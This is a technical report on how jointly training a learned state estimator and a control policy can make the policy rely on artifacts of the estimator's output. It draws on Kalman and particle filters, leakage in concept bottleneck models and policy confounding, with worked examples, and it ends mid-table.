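# Policies that exploit artifacts of a learned state estimator under end-to-end training

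## State estimators, policies and the ways to train them together

A state estimator, or filter, estimates a system's current hidden state from the history of observations and actions, and updates that estimate at each step. Robots and vehicles need filters because their sensors rarely show the whole state. For example, a single camera image doesn't show velocity, and a satellite receiver gives a position with an error of some metres. A policy, the rule that selects actions, then uses the estimate in place of the state. Control engineers traditionally designed the filter and policy separately. Newer methods put neural networks inside the filter, so engineers can train both together solely for success at the task. A policy trained this way can come to depend on quirks of the filter's output that correlate with success in the training data but not elsewhere. Whether that can happen depends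 on what the filter computes and which training signal it receives.

### The decision problem and the belief

The standard formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward. The agent never sees s, and it tries to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

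Kaelbling and colleagues divide an agent that cannot fully observe its environment into a state estimator and a policy. The estimator gives the policy a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state given the history. A single best guess of the state is not always enough, because it leaves out how uncertain the estimate is. A lost robot, for example, may do better to look for a landmark than to drive on, but its best guess could be the same as if it were not lost.

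The Bayes filter updates the belief in two steps. The prediction step pushes the old belief b through the transition function:

b⁻(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The correction step multiplies each predicted probability by the likelihood of the new observation, and a constant η rescales the results so that they sum to one:

b′(s′) = η O(s′, a, o) b⁻(s′)

With the true T and O and no approximation, the outcome is the exact posterior.

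A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates both steps. Four cells lie in a row, the third is the goal, and only the goal looks different. The agent starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. After one move east, prediction gives the four cells probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The agent does not see the goal, which rules out cell 3, and rescaling leaves 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Because cells 1, 2 and 4 look identical, the belief separates them only through the transition model, so a wrong slip probability would shift the belief even if the sensor never erred.

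### Kalman filters and particle filters

In continuous spaces the sum becomes an integral that seldom has a closed form. The Kalman filter covers the main exception: linear dynamics, linear measurements and Gaussian noise. The belief then stays Gaussian, and a mean and a covariance describe it completely. Chiani, Petris and Win (2026), in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter*, present the update as a prediction from the dynamics plus a correction, which is a gain multiplied by the innovation, the gap between the measurement and its predicted value. Take one dimension and a sensor that measures the state directly. If the prediction has mean m and variance P, and the measurement z has noise variance R, then

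K = P / (P + R)

new mean = m + K (z − m)

new variance = (1 − K) P

Suppose the predicted mean is m = 0 with variance P = 1, and the measurement is z = 2 with noise variance R = 1. The gain K is then 0.5, the new mean is 1 and the new variance is 0.5. The new mean is halfway between the prediction and the measurement because the two are equally uncertain. The next prediction step passes the mean and variance through the dynamics, then adds the process noise variance to the variance.

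The variance formula does not include the reading z. A reading of 20 would have moved the mean to 10 and left the variance at 0.5, even though such a reading is almost impossible under the model. The variance depends only on P and R, and somebody had to supply R. If the sensor's real noise variance were 4, the right gain would be 0.2, giving a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.8, but a filter still set to R = 1 would report a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. This is a small case of misspecification, where the true process lies outside the family of models that the filter can represent. Chiani and colleagues assume in their derivation that the model matrices are known perfectly, but add that in practice engineers usually tune the noise covariances by trial.

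A Gaussian has one peak, so it cannot represent a robot's belief that it is on either the fourth floor or the seventh. The particle filter represents the belief by a large set of weighted guesses at the state, called particles. To predict, it moves each particle by a random draw from the motion model. To correct, it weights each particle by how probable the actual observation would be if that particle were the true state. It then resamples by drawing a new set in proportion to the weights, which tends to copy likely particles and drop unlikely ones. The method can approximate beliefs of almost any shape. Its output varies randomly, but this variation shrinks as the number of particles grows.

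### What the exact posterior guarantees

A classical result is that the exact posterior over states is a sufficient statistic for control. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once a policy has this posterior, no further data about past actions or observations would raise the expected reward. An optimal controller can therefore always be split into the two parts described in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025). An estimation policy maps the history to a conditional distribution over states, and an actuation policy then maps that distribution to a control.

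For linear systems with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, a stronger result holds, which is what control theorists usually mean by the separation principle. The controller needs only the mean of the belief. The designer computes the feedback gain as if the controller had the true state, builds the Kalman filter from the sensor and noise models, and connects the two. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that this needs its own proof, because the estimate with the smallest error need not give the lowest control cost. The proof relies on the control input being known, so that it enters the real system and the filter's prediction in the same way and cancels out of the estimation error. The controller's actions therefore can't affect the accuracy of the estimate, and the expected cost splits into a part that depends on the controller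 and a part that no controller can change.

Few systems are this simple. When an action affects what the sensors will show next, a good policy sometimes acts to gain information, and the mean alone is no longer enough. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, attribute the subject's technical difficulty to this circular dependence between control and observations, and say only that estimation and control decouple "in certain cases".

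Sufficiency in the general sense still holds, but only for the exact posterior. A learned filter outputs an approximation, sometimes a rough one, so a policy may well gain from information the filter discarded or from a filter tuned to the task. This is the basic argument for joint training, but it also means that a policy could learn to respond to the filter's particular errors.

### Filters that gradients can pass through

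Each update of a Kalman filter is differentiable, so a filter run over a hundred time steps is a deep network, and gradient descent can train any learnable parts inside it. Haarnoja, Ajay and colleagues built such a network in *Backprop KF* (2016). A convolutional network turned each camera image into a low-dimensional measurement and a noise covariance for that measurement, a Kalman filter combined the measurements over time, and the loss compared the filter's estimates with labelled states. The gradient is computed backwards through the sequence. Each step adds the effect of the filter's internal state on the current error to that state's effect on all later errors, so the convolutional network learns from errors that appear many frames after the image that caused them.

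The test task was to track a red disk that other disks often hid. Training through the filter gave an error of 0.054, and training the image network and the filter separately gave 0.116. The comparison does not isolate the training method, since only the first system had a noise covariance that varied with the image. The separately trained filter used the same covariance whether or not the disk was hidden, and the fitted value was so large that the filter relied almost entirely on its dynamics model.

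Particle filters posed a further problem because gradients do not pass through resampling, which is a random draw. In *Differentiable Particle Filters*, Jonschkowski, Rastogi and Brock (2018) let the gradient stop at resampling, so it covered only a single step. They placed a small Gaussian around each particle to give the belief a density at the true state, and trained the motion and measurement models to raise that density. In *How to Train Your Differentiable Filter*, Kloss, Martius and Bohg (2020) suggest that the blocked gradient does little harm as long as there is a loss at every time step.

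They also compare the two usual losses, which are the mean squared error between the belief's mean and the true state, and the negative log likelihood of the true state under the belief. The negative log likelihood heavily penalises a filter that is confident but wrong. Squared error penalises a misleading variance only indirectly, when it makes later means less accurate.

All of these methods need the true state as a training label. *Discriminative Particle Filter Reinforcement Learning for Complex Partial Observations* (Ma, Karkus and colleagues, 2020) dropped the label and trained the filter on reward. Its particles are vectors whose coordinates have no assigned meaning. One network moves the particles, and another scores how compatible each particle is with the observation. The scores need not form a probability distribution. The resampling step mixes the particle weights with a uniform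 distribution and then corrects for the mixture, which gives approximate gradients. The policy takes the mean particle and some learned summary features as input, and the gradient of the reinforcement learning objective flows back through the policy and then through the filter's update steps.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the weights lose their probabilistic interpretation, but they consider this a benefit. A model that predicts whole images has to account for shadows and wall textures that are irrelevant to finding a path, whereas a score trained on reward doesn't have to reflect them. However, nobody can check such a filter in the usual way, by comparing its estimate with the true value, because the particle vector has no true value.

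### Which loss updates which part

The training schemes differ in where they apply two kinds of loss. A state loss compares the filter's estimate with the true state, while a task loss depends only on how well the policy's actions work.

| Scheme | Loss that updates the filter | Loss that updates the policy | Input to the policy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | State loss | Task loss | True state, for example from a simulator |
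| Staged, filter frozen | State loss, then none | Task loss | Output of the finished filter |
| Staged, filter lightly updated | State loss, then task loss in small steps | Task loss | Output of a slowly changing filter |
| Joint | Task loss, sometimes with a state loss added | Task loss | Output of a filter that changes along with the policy |

Separate training is the learned counterpart of the design that the separation principle justifies for linear systems. The policy first encounters the filter's errors in deployment. In staged training, the policy learns from the filter's output, including its errors, from the start, but the filter is frozen, so the policy's success cannot affect that output. Joint training allows this influence by letting the task loss update the filter. Light updating allows less of it, but is strictly a weak form of joint training, since the task loss still reaches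 the filter.

Real systems do not always fit the table neatly. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) keep the particle filter fixed and add an encoder, a network that compresses the particles into a fixed-length vector for the policy. They train the encoder from reward alone, pretrain it and freeze it, or pretrain it and then fine-tune it at a tenth of the reinforcement learning rate. Because the filter is fixed, all three variants count here as staged training, with the encoder as the first layers of the policy. They also found that some encodings from which the belief can be rebuilt accurately still serve a controller poorly. This finding is relevant to the choice of loss, since a filter trained to estimate the state accurately will not in general match one trained to be useful for the task.

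Papers use "end-to-end" for different kinds of training. Jonschkowski and colleagues use it because their training objective is the accuracy of the whole filter's state estimate, rather than of each component. They trained no policy, and a hand-coded one drove the simulated robot in their main experiments. Ma and colleagues mean that reward trains the filter and the policy at once, while Gupta and colleagues mean that reward trains an encoder behind a fixed filter. In this report, "end-to-end filter training" means that a filter's parts learn together on a state loss, and "joint training" means that the task loss updates both the filter and the policy.

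The low tracking errors in *Backprop KF* and *Differentiable Particle Filters* are evidence about end-to-end filter training, but they do not show what happens when a task loss shapes the filter. Of the systems described here, only the one by Ma and colleagues trains the filter with a task loss. Ma and colleagues set out to show higher reward on tasks including Atari games and visual navigation, not to find out which features of the filter's output the policy used.

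### Filter artifacts

A filter artifact is a feature of the filter's output that reflects how the filter was built or trained, or incidental training conditions, rather than a relation to the state that is expected to persist in deployment. An inaccurate output is not necessarily an artifact. If the reported variance rises whenever something blocks the camera, the rise is not an artifact, because it is informative and should stay so on any road. If the variance is too small because someone set the measurement noise variance R to 1 for a sensor whose noise variance is 4, the excess confidence is an artifact of that setting.

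An artifact can also be useful. When Jonschkowski and colleagues trained the motion model by itself, it reproduced the true noise in the robot's odometry (its own record of its movement). When they trained it through the filter, it overestimated that noise. The resulting extra spread in the particles is an artifact of the training objective, but it improved the filter's tracking. Their measurement model had another artifact, which was that for one view of a wall it favoured positions in dead ends, because the hand-coded policy tended to face a wall squarely only there, just before turning round. That preference is sound as long as the robot moves in the same way. The definition refers to deployment because the same feature can be a reliable cue in one setting and an artifact in another.

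Commuters can develop the same kind of dependence. Suppose a navigation app always shows the car as a dot on the nearest road in its map. Near a certain exit the main road and the slip road run side by side, and every evening the dot jumps from one to the other about a hundred metres before the turn. The driver stops reading the signs and turns when the dot jumps. The jump comes from the snapping rule and the distance between the two roads on the map. One day an update redraws the slip road a little further out, so the dot jumps too late and the driver misses the exit, although the app's position error is no larger than the day before.

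## How joint training makes a policy depend on an artifact

The driver came to rely on the dot because turning when it jumped kept working. Gradient descent on a task loss can similarly make a policy rely on an artifact of the estimator, and the chain rule shows how.

### The gradient that reaches the filter

Write the filter as z = f(h), where h is the history of observations and actions and z is the filter's output, for example a mean and a variance. Write the policy as a = g(z). The filter has adjustable parameters φ and the policy has adjustable parameters θ. For a single decision with task loss L(a), the chain rule gives the policy's gradient

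∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a · ∂g/∂θ

and the filter's gradient

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂a · ∂g/∂z · ∂f/∂φ

The filter's gradient is the product of the effect of the action a on the loss L, the effect of the filter's output z on the action a = g(z), and the effect of the filter's parameters on z. Training averages this product over many episodes. If each estimate depends on earlier ones, the gradient also includes contributions from earlier steps, as in *Backprop KF*. The reward is often not a differentiable function of the action, in which case reinforcement learning replaces ∂L/∂a · ∂g/∂z with −A · ∂ log π(a|z)/∂z, where π(a|z) is the probability of the chosen action given z and A measures how much better the outcome was than expected.

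The true state affects the filter's gradient only through ∂L/∂a, because it determines which action is good. No term in the gradient compares z with the true state, so an artifact in z that leads to the right action lowers the loss as much as an accurate estimate would.

The task loss does not penalize a scrambled z if the policy can unscramble it. Suppose a new filter outputs the robot's position with the sign flipped, and a new policy flips it back before using it. Every action stays the same, so the task loss does too. The same is true of any invertible recoding of z that the policy undoes.

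A state loss does tie z to the state, but only as firmly as its weight λ allows. Let m be the best estimate of the state by squared error, and suppose that near m the task loss falls at a rate c as z increases. The combined loss is then λ(z − m)² − cz plus a constant, and its minimum is at

z = m + c/(2λ)

A larger λ shrinks the displacement but never removes it while it still improves task performance, because the penalty for a small displacement is proportional to its square, while the gain is proportional to the displacement.

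### Reading a quirk and writing one into the filter

A policy can come to depend on an artifact of the filter even in staged training, where the filter is frozen. When part of the filter's output correlates with the right action, the policy's gradient increases the weight on that part.

Joint training adds a second route to dependence, because the task gradient can also change the filter so that its output contains more of the artifact. The factor ∂g/∂z limits this change to parts of the output that the policy already responds to, so the policy's reliance on the artifact and the artifact's strength in the output reinforce each other. Suppose the history contains a signal u, such as the brightness of the room. The filter writes k·u into its output, and the policy multiplies that by a weight w. If u correlates with the right action with strength c, gradient descent increases w at the rate c·k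 and k at the rate c·w.

If c stays at 1 and w and k both start at 0.01, then with a frozen filter w grows by 0.01 per unit of training time, and the product w·k takes about 10,000 units to reach 1. With joint training, w and k both grow exponentially, and the product reaches 1 in under 5 units. The gap is smaller in real training, because c falls as the loss falls and because engineers often rescale a filter's output before the policy receives it. Still, joint training can turn a signal that would be too faint to matter in a frozen filter into a strong one.

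### When an artifact can improve training performance

The exact posterior is a sufficient statistic, so a policy that has it gains no expected reward from a filter artifact. An artifact can therefore help in-sample only in a few situations.

The most common reason is that the filter is misspecified or discards information, so its output is not the exact posterior. A quirk in the output may then restore some of the missing information. For example, a Kalman filter that tracks only position cannot represent whether a door is locked. If the lock disturbs the sensor, the resulting disturbance in the position estimate gives the policy useful information about the door.

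A quirk can also be noise that happens to match the right action in a finite sample. With 100 training episodes, two equally likely correct actions, and a thousand yes-or-no features unrelated to the correct action, the best feature will typically match the correct action in about 66 episodes. With 10,000 episodes, the best feature matches only about 52% of the time, so more data from the same source fixes this problem, but it doesn't fix misspecification.

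Finally, the quirk may add no information but be easier to use. Suppose the belief is a cloud of a thousand particles, and the right action depends on whether more of them lie to the left or the right of a wall. To use the particles directly, the policy network would have to learn where the wall is and compare the two sides. If the cloud is wide when most particles are on the left and narrow otherwise, its width gives the same answer in a single number. Using the width doesn't raise the best achievable reward, but it lets a small network, or one early in training, reach it sooner. Gupta and colleagues likewise showed with their encoders that the form of the information matters as well as its content.

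Sufficiency offers less protection than it seems to, because the posterior is exact only for the training distribution. If dim light goes with the left door in every training building, the true observation function for those buildings includes that relation, and the exact posterior uses it. The relation is an artifact only if someone expects the lighting to differ in deployment, and nobody can tell from the training data alone whether it will. If a building code required every left door to be dimly lit, the same relation would be a reliable cue.

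### Two doors

Consider a robot that must choose the left or the right door, each of which is correct in half of the episodes. Its filter reports a mean, which names the correct door in 80% of episodes, and a variance. The left door is badly lit, so the variance is high in 90% of left-door episodes and in 10% of right-door episodes. Given the correct door, the mean and the variance are independent. (In a real filter a high variance would usually accompany a less accurate mean. The independence keeps the arithmetic simple.)

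When the mean indicates the left door, the odds that left is correct are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. When the variance is high, they are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. If both indicate left, the odds multiply to 36 to 1. If the mean indicates the right door but the variance is high, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of left. Whenever the two disagree, the door indicated by the variance is more likely to be correct, so the best policy ignores the mean.

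| | Variance points to the correct door | Variance points to the wrong door |
|---|---|---|
| Mean names the correct door | 72 | 8 |
| Mean names the wrong door | 18 | 2 |

Following the variance succeeds in 72 + 18 = 90 episodes, and following the mean succeeds in 72 + 8 = 80. Training on reward therefore favors a policy that follows the variance, and gradient descent can find that policy even if the optimizer has no flaw.

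If the building's owner installs equal lighting at both doors, the variance no longer depends on the door, and the policy's success rate falls to 50%. In a building where the right door is the dim one, the success rate falls to 10%. A policy that followed the mean would still succeed in 80% of episodes in both buildings, provided the lighting does not affect the mean.

Hiding the variance from the policy works if the filter is frozen, because the policy then receives only the mean. Under joint training, the task gradient still reaches the filter, which can learn to encode the lighting signal in the mean.

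Here +1 stands for the left door and −1 for the right. The original mean takes the values +0.6 and −0.6, which minimise squared error for a signal that is right 80% of the time. If the filter can also use the lighting signal, the values that minimise squared error are about ±0.95 when the two signals agree and ±0.38 when they disagree, and their sign matches the lighting signal. The rewritten mean has the correct sign in 90% of training episodes, and its average squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.30.

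| Lighting | Correct door, original mean | Correct door, rewritten mean | Squared error, original mean | Squared error, rewritten mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 80% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Equal | 80% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Reversed | 80% | 10% | 0.64 | 2.07 |

Under equal lighting, the rewritten mean is already less accurate than always reporting zero, which would give a squared error of 1. Anyone who measured state accuracy only under training conditions would conclude that joint training had improved the filter.

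Adding a state loss would not prevent this if its labels came from the same buildings, because the rewritten mean also lowers the state loss. A filter trained end to end could learn the same shortcut. However, a state loss penalizes errors in every part of the state, while the task loss mainly penalizes errors that affect the door estimate. If the door is one of twelve quantities that the filter estimates, a state loss may leave a weak lighting cue largely unused, and the task loss may still amplify it.

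### Leakage

One way to describe a filter whose output carries too much is to measure the information in it that its stated meaning does not cover. Let y be the task target, c the true intermediate variable and ĉ the soft estimate of c, for example a probability instead of a yes or no. Leakage is the conditional mutual information

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty, usually in bits. A position estimate leaks if it drifts a few centimetres towards the wall whenever the corridor is crowded and the right action is to slow down in a crowd. Even someone who knew the robot's true position could still learn something about the right action from the drift.

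The measured leakage depends heavily on the choice of c, and zero leakage relative to the true state does not rule out an artifact. In the two-door example, the target y is the correct door, which is also the state. If c is the true door, it already determines y, so the leakage is zero even though the policy depends completely on the lighting. If c is instead the door indicated by the original mean, the variance provides 0.36 bits of information about the correct door beyond what c provides.

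Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this formula with c as the hard (yes-or-no) concept label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) instead compares how much the learned concepts and the true concepts each reveal about the target. It also separates leakage about the task from leakage between concepts, where the output for one concept carries information about another.

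### What concept bottleneck models show

Most of the measurements come from concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers in two parts. A concept predictor estimates named properties of an image, such as whether a bird has a striped belly, and a label predictor then names the species from those estimates alone. The concept predictor corresponds to the filter and the label predictor to the policy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed three ways to train the pair, which Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) write out formally in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*

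Independent training fits the concept predictor to concept labels and the label predictor to the true concepts. This corresponds to training a filter and a policy separately, and it has the same weakness. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that the label predictor does not receive noisy concept estimates until test time. Sequential training, which corresponds to staged training, also fits the concept predictor to concept labels, but then freezes it and trains the label predictor on its output. Joint training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, so the label loss also changes the concept predictor.

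Ragkousis and Parbhoo compared these regimes on handwritten digits, using measured properties such as thickness and slant as concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using only 45 of the 112 concepts. "Hard" in the table means that the label predictor receives yes-or-no concepts in both training and testing. All figures are percentages for the same type of label predictor.

| Training | Digits: label accuracy | Digits: concept accuracy | Birds: label accuracy | Birds: concept accuracy |
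|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 46.3 | 89.9 | 56.1 | 94.8 |
| Independent | 45.1 | 89.9 | 53.7 | 94.8 |
| Sequential | 52.3 | 89.9 | 65.2 | 94.8 |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 56.1 | 90.6 | 64.1 | 95.0 |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 95.0 | 87.9 | 69.4 | 94.8 |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 98.2 | 83.4 | 72.3 | 94.2 |

On the digits, joint training with a weak concept loss more than doubled label accuracy while the concepts became less accurate, so the soft values must have carried something else about the digit. The effect was smaller on the birds. In a third dataset, intensive-care records, label accuracy ranged only from 82.6% to 83.7%. Joint training evidently does not always leak heavily, and the weight λ matters about as much as the choice of regime.

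Ragkousis and Parbhoo also estimated leakage in bits on a reduced set of three digits. They sorted the images into 15 groups by their true concepts and checked whether soft values could separate the digits further within a group. The soft values did so in three groups with sequential training, with a largest gain of 0.230 bits, and in six groups with joint training, with a largest gain of 0.968 bits. They attribute the difference to the label predictor's influence on the concept probabilities, which no longer reflect the concept predictor's real confidence. The same mechanism changed the mean in the two-door example.

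Sequential training also leaks information, because a frozen predictor's soft output can still carry structure from the image. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to classify digits as odd or even from only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data without any 4s or 5s. It should have done no better than chance, but it did much better.

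Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, put that model's accuracy at about 69%. In their own version of the task, they got 67% with soft concepts and 51% with hard ones. They also built a simpler task from four clusters of points, in which the true concept is independent of the label. A soft concept score measures roughly how far a point lies from the boundary between the two concept classes, and this distance differed between clusters. The model could therefore predict the label from the soft score, with 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for hard concepts.

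Another of their datasets closely resembles the two-doors example. All the points with one label lie where the two concept classes overlap, so uncertainty about the concept is the best clue to the label. A classifier that received a single hard concept reached 52% accuracy. Lockhart and colleagues then ran the concept predictor many times with randomly disabled neurons and averaged the yes-or-no answers to give the classifier an estimate of the uncertainty, which raised accuracy to 95%. They count this as a legitimate use of uncertainty rather than leakage, which is reasonable as long as the overlap persists. If the overlap came from bad lighting in one building, the classifier would be depending on an artifact.

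Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak and whether leakage is a fault. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that a model with hard concepts and separate concept training cannot leak by definition, while Mahinpei and colleagues suspect that leakage may occur with any form of concept. The formula allows leakage from hard concepts in principle, since the errors in a yes-or-no output can depend on the label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* also grants that leakage between concepts can help a model correct its own errors, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), judging by its title, defends leakage. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) list a bottleneck too small for the task among the proposed causes of leakage. This agrees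 with the argument that quirks help most when the intermediate output omits something the task needs.

A bottleneck can also reduce dependence on incidental cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and changed the backgrounds for the test. Bottleneck models relied less on the background than ordinary classifiers did, because many species share each concept, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds. They stress that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts. The experiment compared models with and without a supervised bottleneck, so it supports some form of state supervision but does not show which training regime is safer.

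The closest case to a filter with a policy is in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), where simulated agents cook together and choose actions through a concept bottleneck. Joint training reached comparable reward to a sequential version that blocked the task gradient from reaching the concept predictor. The work presents this as reassurance that joint training was not "hacking" the concept estimates. The result is some evidence that the task gradient did not greatly increase reward there, perhaps because the concepts already contained what the task needed. But two policies with comparable reward in the training environment may still use different information, and one may perform worse than the other elsewhere.

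### Leakage poisoning

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied whether leaked information does harm under distribution shift. They let a simulated expert replace predicted concepts with their true values at test time, which should help most when the input is degraded. They tested nine models on four image datasets, two of which they also used in versions with most concepts removed. For the main shift they added salt-and-pepper noise, which sets up to 10% of an image's colour values to their minimum or maximum.

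Some of the models had a bypass, a path that carries image features to the label predictor alongside the concepts. A bypass improves accuracy on clean data when the concepts are incomplete. With only a quarter of the bird concepts, a plain bottleneck reached 56% and a model that represents each concept by a flexible vector reached 74%.

The drawback appeared on noisy images. The table shows label accuracy in percent on the bird images with the full set of concepts. Both post-hoc models start from an ordinary classifier and read the concepts from its internal activations, but only one has a bypass.

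| Model | Clean, nothing corrected | Noisy, nothing corrected | Clean, all concepts corrected | Noisy, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck, jointly trained | 71.0 | 14.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Post-hoc, no bypass | 69.0 | 3.8 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Post-hoc, with bypass | 71.8 | 4.3 | 88.1 | 50.3 |

Noise ruined every model's own predictions. Once the expert had corrected all the concepts, the models without a bypass did as well on noisy images as on clean ones. The model with a bypass lost 38 points, even though every concept it received was correct. The standard deviation between runs reached 10 points for the post-hoc models, far less than that loss. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues named the effect leakage poisoning. The correction replaces the concepts, but the bypass still carries features of the degraded image that are unlike any the label predictor was trained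 on.

The two-door policy that follows the variance fails in the same way. When the lighting is reversed, it still succeeds in only 10% of episodes if the mean is replaced with the true door but the estimator's variance output is not replaced.

The plain bottleneck was jointly trained and still recovered completely, because the expert's corrections overwrote its whole intermediate output with constants, so the table does not show that joint training is harmful in itself. Another jointly trained version passed on unbounded scores instead of probabilities, which leaves more room for extra information. In tasks with incomplete concepts, its accuracy fell as the expert corrected more concepts. Its label predictor had evidently learned to use information in the scores beyond the concepts they represented.

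Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also built a model that shrinks the leaked part when its concept predictions are uncertain, as they tend to be on unfamiliar images. On bird images with 5% noise, incomplete concepts and no corrections, it reached 30% accuracy, compared with 24% for the flexible-vector model. Its advantage was much larger after corrections, up to about 48 points on one animal dataset. They note that it may still fail when an image is so degraded that even an expert can't identify the concepts.

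### From concepts to filters

These results apply to filters to the extent that the two systems share a structure. Both have an intermediate output with a stated meaning, a downstream part trained only for task success, and a loss whose gradient may or may not reach the upstream part. A state vector that omits something the task needs corresponds to an incomplete set of concepts, and a learned noise covariance that varies with the camera image corresponds to a soft concept score. In a linear Kalman filter with fixed noise settings, the variance does not depend on the readings, so it cannot carry information about them.

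A more serious difference is that a filter is supposed to report its uncertainty, while studies of concept models often treat anything beyond the hard label as suspect. For example, whether a robot should look for a landmark depends on its belief about its position, not on its true position. If y is the best action given the history, even the exact posterior can have positive leakage relative to the true state. A high I(y; ĉ | c) in a filter is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove there is an artifact.

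Concept models also have no time dimension. A filter feeds its output back into its next update, which can weaken a signal that training has written into the mean. If the state does not change and the Kalman gain is 0.5, each update halves any offset in the mean, and only about 3% remains after five updates. With a gain of 0.2, about a third remains. Joint training could teach the estimator to write the signal just before the decision, or to lower the gain so that the signal lasts. A filter built as an unconstrained recurrent network could store the signal. None of the concept experiments tests which of these happens.

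A robot's action partly determines what its filter observes next, whereas a classifier's answer does not change the next image it receives. A policy can therefore help create the correlations that it then exploits.

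## Artifacts created by the behaviour of the policy

In the two-door example, the lighting differed between the doors before the robot arrived. Other artifacts arise only from the robot's own regular behaviour. If the robot always takes the same route after the same signal, its position shows which signal it received, so the policy can read the position instead of remembering the signal. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this effect policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. The correlation between history and state holds while the policy keeps to its usual trajectories, but it can vanish when something pushes the robot off them.

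### A signal the agent stops remembering

The main example is a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end is correct. After that, it sees only its own location. It receives +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The colour of the correct goal is the hidden state, and an agent that must handle any route through the maze has to remember the signal all the way.

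Early in training the agent wanders, so its location reveals little about the signal. Later it finds a shortest path to each goal. After a green signal it moves up and follows the top of the maze, and after a purple signal it moves down and follows the bottom. Other routes are just as short, but once the agent settles on two that don't overlap, its location can replace a memory of the signal.

The change is gradual. Suppose the two signals are equally likely, and the agent takes the matching path with probability p. Its path then carries 1 − H(p) bits of information about the signal, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. This rises from 0 bits at p = 0.5 to 0.53 at p = 0.9 and 0.92 at p = 0.99, out of a possible 1 bit.

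As the location becomes more reliable, training does less to preserve the memory of the signal. In a jointly trained system, the policy stops responding to the part of the filter's output that stores the signal, so the factor ∂g/∂z in the filter's gradient shrinks for that part. As with the lighting cue, a state loss on the same trajectories might not help, because a filter that infers the goal's colour from the location would be correct on nearly every training step.

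Suau and colleagues observed this forgetting in a policy network that took its last 10 observations as input. They fed it each observation history twice, once with the true signal and once with the signal's colour swapped, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap had almost no effect. After 10,000 training steps, it had a strong effect in the top right cell, near the goal. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, while the effect in the starting cell had grown. The network had learned to use the remembered signal near the goal and then stopped using it.

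Elapsed time can replace the state in the same way. If every episode starts in the same cell and the agent always makes the same moves, the step count determines its location, so the agent can use the step count instead of observing where it is. Suau and colleagues based this example on earlier findings that video-game agents relied on the game timer and background clouds, which happened to track their progress through a level.

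### The formal definition

A state representation Φ keeps some variables from the history and drops the rest. Let s be the full history, a an action and s′ the history one step later. Suau and colleagues say that a policy π confounds Φ if, for some s, a and s′,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or

P^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ P^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

R is the reward and P is the probability of the next representation. The left side of each line covers only histories that π produces. On the right side, "do" means that an outside intervention sets the kept variables to the given values, so that side covers every history compatible with those values, including histories π would never produce.

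In the T-Maze, suppose the representation Φ keeps only the agent's location. Under the optimal policy, an agent that reaches the green goal always receives +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone places the agent at the green goal, the reward can be +1 or −1. The reward distributions in these two cases differ, so the policy confounds the representation.

Suau and colleagues also prove that if a policy's own trajectories require fewer variables than the task does in general, the smaller representation is confounded. An optimal policy is especially likely to allow this reduction because its past actions leave regular traces in later states. The definition does not cover whether the agent will ever leave its usual trajectories, which depends on the deployment, as with any filter artifact.

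A second grid, Key2Door, shows how the risk changes as a policy improves. The agent must fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other, and it starts much closer to the key. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated what happens at location 6, just before the door, for policies that choose the optimal action with different probabilities. Continuing to the door is worth 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't.

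| Probability of the optimal action | Probability that the agent has the key at location 6 | Value of turning back if it has no key |
|---|---|---|
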